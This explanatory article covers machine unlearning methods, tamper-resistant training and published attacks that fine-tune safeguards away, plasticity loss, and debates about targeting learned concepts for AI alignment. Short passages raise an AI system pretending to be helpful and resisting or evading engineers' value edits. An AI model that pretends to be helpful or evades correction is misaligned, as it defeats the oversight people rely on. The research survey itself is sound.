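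The three-weight learner shows why this can work without locating anything. After unlearning, its weights are (0, 4.90, 3) and it answers 0 and 3*x*. Those answers don't reveal that *b* is 4.90. A student that starts with every weight at 0.1 has to raise *c* to 3 to imitate the teacher, but doesn't need to raise *b*. It therefore learns the wanted behaviour without copying the leftover weight, even if the engineer doesn't know which weight that was.

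If the second kind of question also depended on *b*, the student would have to rebuild *b* and could then relearn the first skill quickly. But a learner that had been taught only the second skill could also learn the first quickly. Distillation can make a model about as ignorant as one that never saw the data, but it can't make the skill harder to learn than it would be for a model that never saw the data.

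The random start also guards against subliminal learning, which mostly occurred when teacher and student shared their original weights. The student can still learn faults from the teacher's visible answers. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on the wanted problems, compared with 80% for the maximum-entropy teacher, and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted ones, compared with 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was also less robust than the maximum-entropy teacher's student.

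Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting it from a damaged copy of the teacher:

*w*(student) = (1 − α)*w*(teacher) + αβ*N*

*N* is a set of random weights, β scales the noise, and α sets how much of the teacher to destroy. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and no noise, *b* falls from 4.90 to 1.96. The first lesson with the old answer then brings the answer back to only 0.19, instead of 1.20. But *c* also falls, from 3 to 1.2, and distillation has to repair it.

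More damage gave more robustness but required more computation. For Korean the trade-off was roughly linear, while for arithmetic the improvement became meaningful only when α was at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data. β mattered less than α, and simply shrinking the weights also worked.

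The advantage was smaller in a more realistic test, which involved removing hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the model Gemma 2 2B. Relearning slowed, but the model lost about 5 points on a test of general knowledge, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training. A developer that already distils its models to make them cheaper to run could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

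### Suppressing selected neurons

The method in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, from September 2026, keeps all the original weights and suppresses particular neurons when the forgotten subject comes up. It has three steps:

1. Run the model over the forget set and select the neurons in the last four layers whose activations vary most from one example to another.
2. Attach a small network, called a router, to each of these layers. At every token, the router reads the layer's activations and multiplies each selected neuron by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate.
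3. Train only the routers, so that gates close on the forget set and stay open on the retain set.

The training loss is

average gate on forget set + λ(average gate on retain set − 1)²

If a router couldn't tell the two sets apart, both averages would settle at 1 − 1/(2λ), which is 0.5 when λ = 1. On TOFU, Prenkaj and colleagues measured averages of 0.01 to 0.06 on the forget set and 0.79 to 0.85 on the retain set, so the routers respond to the subject.

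The choice of neurons matters, since gating the same number of random neurons in the same layers barely changed the model's behavior. But the selection is rough. Depending on the model, between 27% and 59% of the selected neurons would also have been chosen from the retain set. The loss depends only on the average gate, so it doesn't determine which of the selected neurons a router should close. In one test, selecting a fifth as many neurons made both forgetting and usefulness worse, because the routers closed the remaining gates further.

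In tests using questions about 20 real people, the method reduced the model's recall of the facts it was meant to forget from 0.53 to 0.05. With adversarial prompts, recall was also 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the best competing method. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 68.1% to 63.6%.

Deleting the routers restores the original model exactly, so Prenkaj and colleagues go too far in concluding that the knowledge is gone. For any given text, the activations before the last four layers also match the original model's, so a probe there would find as much as before. The paper tests adversarial prompts but not relearning. The method seems to suit a company that controls its model and may want to reverse the change, but not a model that anyone can download.

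### Training a model to resist relearning

Ordinary unlearning leaves *b* large because *b* doesn't affect the learner's current answers once *a* is zero. But *b* still affects how the learner answers after further lessons. From (0, *b*), one lesson with the old answer makes the learner answer 0.05*b*². An engineer who simulates that lesson and penalises the result will therefore push *b* towards zero.

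Tampering attack resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa and colleagues, applies this idea to language models. It looks for weights *w* that minimise

λ₁ × average resistance loss(attack(*w*)) + λ₂ × retain loss(*w*)

The term attack(*w*) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model. Training starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. The software repeatedly fine-tunes copies of the model as attackers might, measures how well the safeguard survived in each copy, and adjusts the original so that the safeguard would survive better. This is a nested optimisation, because each step of the defender's training includes a short training run by the simulated attacker. To save computation, the software treats each attack as a fixed shift in the weights when it calculates the defender's gradients.

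The choice of resistance loss made a large difference. When the defender tried only to raise the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, and the attacker then quickly recovered. For hazardous knowledge, making the attacked model's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better and eventually held off the attacker throughout the simulated run. In tests with up to 26 attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues reported that safeguards withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

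The small learner suggests why such protection wears off. No lesson can restore the skill if *a* and *b* are both exactly zero, but if they are merely small and equal, each lesson increases them by about 5%. Dividing both by ten then adds only about 47 lessons to the number needed to restore the skill. A defence that looks perfect in a ten-lesson simulation may only delay an attacker who keeps training the model.

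Later evaluations found much less durability. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qi and colleagues repeated the tests of TAR and another defence with different random seeds, training software or data. These changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which reported that papers on defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers found that the best withstood several hundred.

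Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering general ability by no more than a tenth. The published TAR model's worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any tampering, it scored only about 0.18 on a test of general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. These tests measured whether models refuse harmful requests, so they are weaker evidence about attempts to remove knowledge.

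Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens if an attacker keeps attacking. They applied six defences to four models and ran 72 attacks, and every model ended up more harmful than it was at release. In one set of runs on Llama 3.1, the defended models finished almost as harmful as the undefended one. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, though that model was less capable from the start. In some other runs, the attack damaged the model's general abilities, which is what some defences aim for. The researchers ran each attack only once and did not test TAR.

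Defending against weak attacks is more realistic. Hossain and colleagues limited the length of the attack and the share of harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster for these conditions. Booster then lowered one model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can impose such limits on its customers.

Tamper-resistant training doesn't require the engineer to interpret any weights, but it does depend on a good guess about what data and update rule an attacker will use and how long they will keep training. A developer who publishes a model has to make that guess before the attacker chooses any of these.

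### Losing the ability to learn by accident

Networks can also become hard to teach without anyone intending it. Dohare and colleagues call this loss of plasticity, which differs from forgetting, where a network gets worse at old tasks. They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a simple linear classifier, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

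This can happen even when the task doesn't change. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk under constant conditions for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, it failed every attempt.

Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, like the learner that outputs 0 for everything and so has no slope to learn from. Weights had also grown large, and the remaining units had become too similar to each other. Dohare and colleagues repaired this with continual backpropagation, which adds occasional resets to ordinary training. For each unit, the software keeps a running average of

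size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

A unit with an output of 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.3 scores 0.05, while one with an output of 2 and the same weights scores 1. Every so often, the software resets the unit with the lowest average score by giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's output. The unit is then much like the learner at (0, *b*), which outputs 0 but learns quickly. Because the new unit's score starts at zero, the software doesn't reset it again for a while.

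An image classifier that gradually learned 100 classes with ordinary training ended up 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap, although it reset only about one unit in the last layer every 200 steps. Shrink and Perturb, a cruder method that slightly shrinks all the weights and adds noise at each step, helped less. Lee and colleagues used nearly the same operation at much greater strength to destroy leftover knowledge. Continual backpropagation depends on the network's current state, but it only requires measuring how much each unit contributes, not knowing what the unit represents.

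Language models have the problem too. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in a repeating sequence. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at learning it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle and one with 83 million weights only after the seventh, but the delay grew more slowly than model size. They also found signs of the problem when the mix of languages stayed the same.

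The repair for language models is less certain. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that another method of recycling neurons helped moderately with images but less with language, where introducing new tasks gradually worked well. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked inactive units, growing weights and other internal signs, but none reliably showed whether a model could still learn. To find out, an engineer therefore has to train a copy and see how fast it improves, as researchers do to check unlearning.

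## The argument that learned content is inaccessible

Engineers can test a network, measure its activations or train a copy of it before they decide what to change. An animal gets its genes before it has learned anything, so they can't be chosen by examining what its brain has learned. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner used this to argue that genes can't act directly on most of what a person learns, and that programmers face much the same obstacle with a neural network.

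### From the genome to the fear of death

Turner's main example is the fear of death. One might suppose that evolution built this fear in with a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death and makes them afraid. The argument against such a circuit runs as follows:

1. The genome, an animal's full set of genetic instructions, exists before the animal learns anything.
2. People learn the concept of death, and nobody could predict from the genome which neurons will come to represent it.
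3. A circuit that genes lay down in advance can respond to a concept only if it can find the neurons that represent it.
4. Genes therefore can't directly attach fear to the learned concept of death.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, and money already spent. Raw sensory signals are different because they arrive at predictable places. Genes could connect the nerve cells leaving the eye to a crude detector for cute faces, and that detector to reward.

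Turner denies only that genes can address the concept of death directly. They can still make a fear of death very likely by shaping the brain's learning rules and rewards. With the two-number learner, the instruction "set *a* to 0.4" corrects a learner at (1, 5) but ruins one at (5, 1). Genes would have to encode an instruction like this before either learner existed.

A programmer who wants an AI system to value trees has a similar problem. Before training, the programmer would have to write a function that takes the system's activations and returns the system's estimate of how many trees there are, without knowing which activations will represent trees.

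Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, gives a more pointed example. Suppose a programmer has the code that trains an image classifier from random weights, but doesn't control the pictures. Byrnes says no edit to the code could make the trained model confused specifically about the shape of Toyota Camry tyres. This is slightly too strong. The programmer could include a Camry recogniser in the code and use it to corrupt the matching pictures, much as engineers filter data with a classifier. But someone would first have to build the recogniser, so the code would already contain the knowledge that training was supposed to supply. Genes might carry a crude detector for snakes, but hardly one for every idea a person can learn.

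### Learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up over 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Byrnes holds that its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify. This is a hypothesis, and some researchers think that genes specify much more of the cortex's machinery. Turner's argument doesn't depend on all of it, since a concept can be hard to find even in a partly innate brain.

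The steering subsystem can do a good deal, such as trigger reflexes, without reading what the learning subsystem has learned. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding in the upper visual field often means a bird is attacking. A brainstem circuit with its own visual processing detects the shape and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex may also learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but genes can't specify which of its neurons will do so.

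The steering subsystem also sends rewards. According to Byrnes, the cortex learns in broadly similar ways in squirrels and humans, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts. The steering subsystem can also change what the cortex learns from by directing attention, as the human brainstem does towards faces. An engineer does similar things by overriding actions, changing rewards and choosing training data.

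Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem has no information about debt, popularity or soy sauce unless some further mechanism supplies it. An experiment on rats suggests that such mechanisms exist.

### The salt-starved rats

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats fitted with tubes that delivered liquid straight into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, followed by a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea. A different lever and sound came before sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

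After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe salt shortage. The rats had never been in this state. The next day, the levers appeared without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared that day, then sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the attraction partly reversed, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

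Genes could plausibly contain the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, but the connection between this lever and salt had to be learned, because the researchers invented it. The innate rule and the learned connection still worked together immediately.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why this is hard for standard theories of learning to account for. A model-free learner stores a single value for the lever, based on past outcomes, and that value was negative. A model-based learner also remembers that the lever leads to salt, but if it judges salt by its own past tastings, it will still assign a negative value, because all of them were unpleasant. The rats must have combined the memory that salt follows the lever with a new valuation of salt.

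Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula, which in simplified form is

value now = learned value + ln κ

Here κ represents the state of the brain and body, and equals 1 in normal conditions. If the salt lever's learned value is −2 and κ rises to 55, then ln κ is about 4 and the lever's value becomes 2. But the same κ would raise the value of the lever that predicted nothing from 0 to 4, and the rats kept ignoring that lever. κ must therefore apply only to cues for salt, and the formula doesn't explain how the brain identifies those cues.

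Byrnes, in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), considered three ways it might do so. He preferred a small learning circuit that receives the taste signal from the tongue and a sample of cortical activity, and learns which cortical patterns come just before salt. Genes can specify this wiring because the taste signal arrives at a predictable place. Suppose a cortical neuron responds to the lever, and each pairing of the lever with salt closes a tenth of the gap between the strength of that neuron's connection and 1. A connection that starts at 0 reaches 0.995 after 50 pairings. The same rule strengthens the right connection in two rats even if the lever activates neuron 17 in one and neuron 4,032 in the other.

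An innate circuit can then multiply the prediction of salt by −1 in normal conditions and by 1 when the body is short of salt. The lever's value changes from −0.995 to 0.995 without any new learning. Training the salt predictor is like training a probe on a network's activations, except that the labels come from taste signals.

Byrnes has since withdrawn many details of that post but keeps its central idea in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which places the innate response in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some physiological evidence fits this account. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal salt levels tasted salt, activity in their midbrain dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. After salt depletion, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had. The response to the taste itself therefore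 depends on the state of the body. Robinson and Berridge measured activity in other rats' brains and found that the lever and the salt shortage together raised it in reward-related areas far more than the shortage did alone. Neither result shows how the brain links the lever to the taste.

Byrnes concedes that the rats could instead have learned from experience that salt is good when they are short of it, and generalised to the lever. Their ordinary feed probably contained a little salt, and they may sometimes have run slightly low. Byrnes thinks this explanation is less likely but worth checking.

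Another experiment shows how limited the access may be. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. Byrnes suspects the delay matters, because the salt arrived as soon as the lever retracted, whereas these rats had to press a lever, walk to a tray and open a flap. In a related test, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when full, but rarely went to the tray afterwards.

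If this is right, innate circuits respond mainly to what the animal expects in the next few seconds. In a January 2026 update, Byrnes allows that some of these predictions extend further into the future in humans.

The evidence from rats weakens the argument that an innate circuit can't respond to a concept if genes can't specify the concept's location in advance. The circuit can find the location during the animal's life if the body supplies a signal at the right moments. The body supplies such a signal for salt but not for death, since no receptor detects death and nobody learns the concept by experiencing it.

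### Picking out a concept by examples

Critics of Turner's argument proposed a more general way to find a concept. The genome comes before learning, but the circuits it builds keep working afterwards. Genes could store a few compressed cues for a tree and, once the brain had developed, connect a response to whichever neuron reacted most strongly to them. The cues would only have to distinguish a tree from the other concepts the brain had learned, not define it exactly.

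An invented example with three neurons shows what this requires:

| What the neuron represents | Average response to three pictures of trees | Response to a picture of a lawn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenness | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Trees | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pictures of trees | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Choosing the neuron that responds most strongly to the tree pictures selects the one that detects greenness. Subtracting each neuron's response to the lawn corrects this, but the other two neurons still tie, and only a real tree, not another picture, would separate them.

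Turner replied that such schemes sound plausible mainly because nobody has tried them, and that most would fail in practice. Turner estimated about a 4–8% chance that they explain a significant share of human mental life, and later lowered a similar estimate to 3%.

For artificial networks, this pessimism now looks too strong. Engineers routinely find directions from contrasting examples, using software that works even on models trained after it was written. The programmer fixes the procedure in advance, and the procedure measures the learned state, so a person can target learned content without knowing where it is. This is still a long way from reliable control, since the probes that detected concepts almost perfectly barely steered the model.

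Supplying the examples is harder for genes. One critic suggested identifying death by its relations to other experiences, since it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to act. Turner replied that most of these concepts are also learned, so something would have to find them first.

### Simple signals that lead to learned concepts

Genes may be able to influence which concept forms, without having to identify it afterwards. A newly hatched chick follows a large moving thing nearby, which is normally its parent. As it follows, its brain learns to recognise that individual, and the chick then relies on this recognition instead of the crude signals of size and movement. If the nearest moving thing is a human, the chick follows the human. One critic proposed that sexual attraction, jealousy and empathy develop similarly, each starting from signals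 such as faces, voices and tone.

Turner accepts that imprinting happens but says it does not count against the argument, because the innate circuit responds only to what the chick sees. Turner also asks what simple signal could reliably lead to something as abstract as "this person is cheating me". The disagreement is partly about the word "directly". The chick's genes produce lasting behaviour towards a learned concept without accessing that concept, by determining what the chick learns from. The method fails when the early environment is unusual, because nothing checks what the chick has learned.

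A related objection is that the cortex may learn partly by predicting signals from much older circuits, which control hunger, fear and hormones. If so, concepts that matter for survival would become connected to those circuits as a by-product. For example, the thought of a dangerous person with a weapon can make the heart race. Turner agreed that the original argument should have discussed this, but wanted evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

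The fear of death may not need a connection of its own. Someone who cares about friends and plans can work out that death would end both. Supporters of Turner's view add that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't a long sleep. Critics answer that small children who endanger themselves may not have formed the concept of death yet. Both accounts predict fearless toddlers, so this evidence doesn't favour either.

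### Whether concepts form in predictable places

Another critic questioned whether the locations are unpredictable. Signals such as heat on the elbow arrive at known places in the brain. If the distances between concepts are also predictable, these known places might determine where all the other concepts are. Similarly, a table of distances between cities determines the shape of a map, and a few known positions determine its orientation.

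Turner answers by pointing to people blind from birth, whose brains develop dramatically different functional areas. In them, a circuit that located the concept of a person by its usual distance from the visual areas would pick out the wrong place. Blind people still care about others, so Turner infers that such a circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important cause of caring.

The critic replied that changing the brain's physical layout doesn't necessarily change how the concept connects to others in the computation. Genes might also provide several routes to the same concept, such as one through voices. The evidence from blindness therefore counts strongly against a single fixed location near the visual areas, but less strongly against other arrangements.

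Artificial networks allow a cleaner test. In an ordinary layer, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves every output the same. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such arrangements. The task favors none of them, so the random starting weights determine which neuron takes which role. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five models that started from different random weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same inputs.

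The relations between concepts are more alike across models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues trained a translator between the text representations of different models without giving it any matching pairs of texts. This could work only if the representations had similar overall shapes, so the critic's map analogy is partly right. But the translator needed many samples from each trained model to find out how the representations lined up, so nobody could have written down the alignment before the models were trained.

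Brains have less of this symmetry because innate wiring brings sight, hearing and touch to different regions. This makes rough locations easier to predict in a brain than in an artificial layer, but they are much too coarse to identify the particular neurons that represent death.

### Raising the value of a learned concept

Some proposals accept that an engineer has to wait until a concept forms and then look for it. Byrnes has described one for AI systems that learn a model of the world and assign a value to each thought, as Byrnes thinks the brain does. Once the system has learned what people mean by "human flourishing", engineers would find the activations that represent that meaning and set their value very high. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and doesn't know whether it would lead to a good future.

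Byrnes compares the result to someone who becomes fascinated by the moon after a person they greatly admire praises it. They might collect moon-themed cards, train as an astronaut, and oppose a villain who planned to blow up the moon. In the simplest version, the value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its parts. If the thought of hanging up a moon poster is half about the moon and half about posters, raising the moon's value from 0 to 10 raises the thought's value by 5. A single edit therefore changes the value of every plan that involves the concept, so the engineer doesn't have to list the plans.

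To find the concept of human flourishing, engineers might record which neurons respond when someone in a video says "human flourishing". But those neurons may represent a person saying the words, or a person saying them in a video. The same ambiguity arises with trees and pictures of trees, but here it could be disastrous, because a system that valued the wrong concept might fill the world with recordings of the phrase.

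Byrnes accepts the objection and replies that engineers would check the candidate before changing its value, by studying when else the neurons respond and what they connect to. These checks should eliminate the crudest mistakes, but they can't rule out another neighbouring concept that fits all the tests. A capable system pursuing the concept will consider plans very unlike the test examples, and two neighbouring concepts are most likely to differ on those plans.

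Other targets are even harder to find. To locate "I am being helpful", engineers would have to observe the system being sincerely helpful, but a system that was only pretending would behave the same way. Byrnes chose human flourishing partly because the system can learn about it by watching other people.

The edit also has to come after the system understands the concept but before it can resist or evade the change, and Byrnes can only hope that there is such a gap. The system then keeps learning after the edit. If recharging its battery helps it promote human flourishing, recharging will acquire some value of its own, and values like this could eventually compete with the original one.

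### Retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes changing what a system searches for. He assumes that a capable system contains a general search process and learns concepts people would recognise. Engineers would find the search process and the concept they want the system to pursue, then make that concept the goal of the search. In the same way, a navigation app can find a route to a new destination without being retrained.

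Critics in the discussion doubted that trained systems have such a convenient design. A chess program searches through possible moves, but it also relies on shortcuts that are useful only for winning. If an engineer changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, its estimates of which moves are promising would mislead its search, and its stored table of endgames would be useless. Training tends to favour shortcuts like these because they save so much computation.

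Wentworth replied that many shortcuts can serve any goal. For example, a program in a maze can estimate the remaining distance to the exit by ignoring the walls. From the point (0, 0), the straight-line distance to an exit at (3, 4) is 5, and if the exit moves to (6, 8), the same formula gives 10. A memorised table of walking distances to the old exit would not help after the move. Retargeting would therefore be easy for a system that mostly calculates its shortcuts and hard for one that mostly stores them.

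Wentworth also pointed to people, who take on arbitrary tasks all the time. A colleague had been asked to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, among many other things. But people are much better at some tasks than others. They also constantly set themselves subgoals, and Wentworth would replace only the outermost goal, leaving the system to choose its own subgoals. Engineers would have to be able to tell which goal was the outermost.

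Retargeting requires more complete knowledge than most methods do. One critic noted that a partial understanding of a network can help people catch a model planning something harmful but is useless for retargeting. Wentworth didn't think the basic version was robust enough to try on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* describes a difficulty that remains even if engineers find the concept they were looking for. Its example is an 18th-century altruist who, wondering whether to eat meat, asks whether animals have souls. The altruist cares about something real, but "soul" is a poor description of it. A system's concept of human values might be just as vague when engineers connect it to the search. As the system learns more, the concept could become more precise in several ways, just as "soul" might become "able to suffer"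 or "able to reason", and the original edit doesn't determine which.

As a remedy, it suggests making the retargeting part of training, for example by rewarding the system at every step for pursuing the right target. Training would then sharpen the concept as the system's abilities grew. The engineers would themselves need a good specification of the target, because training on a weak substitute could sharpen the wrong concept.
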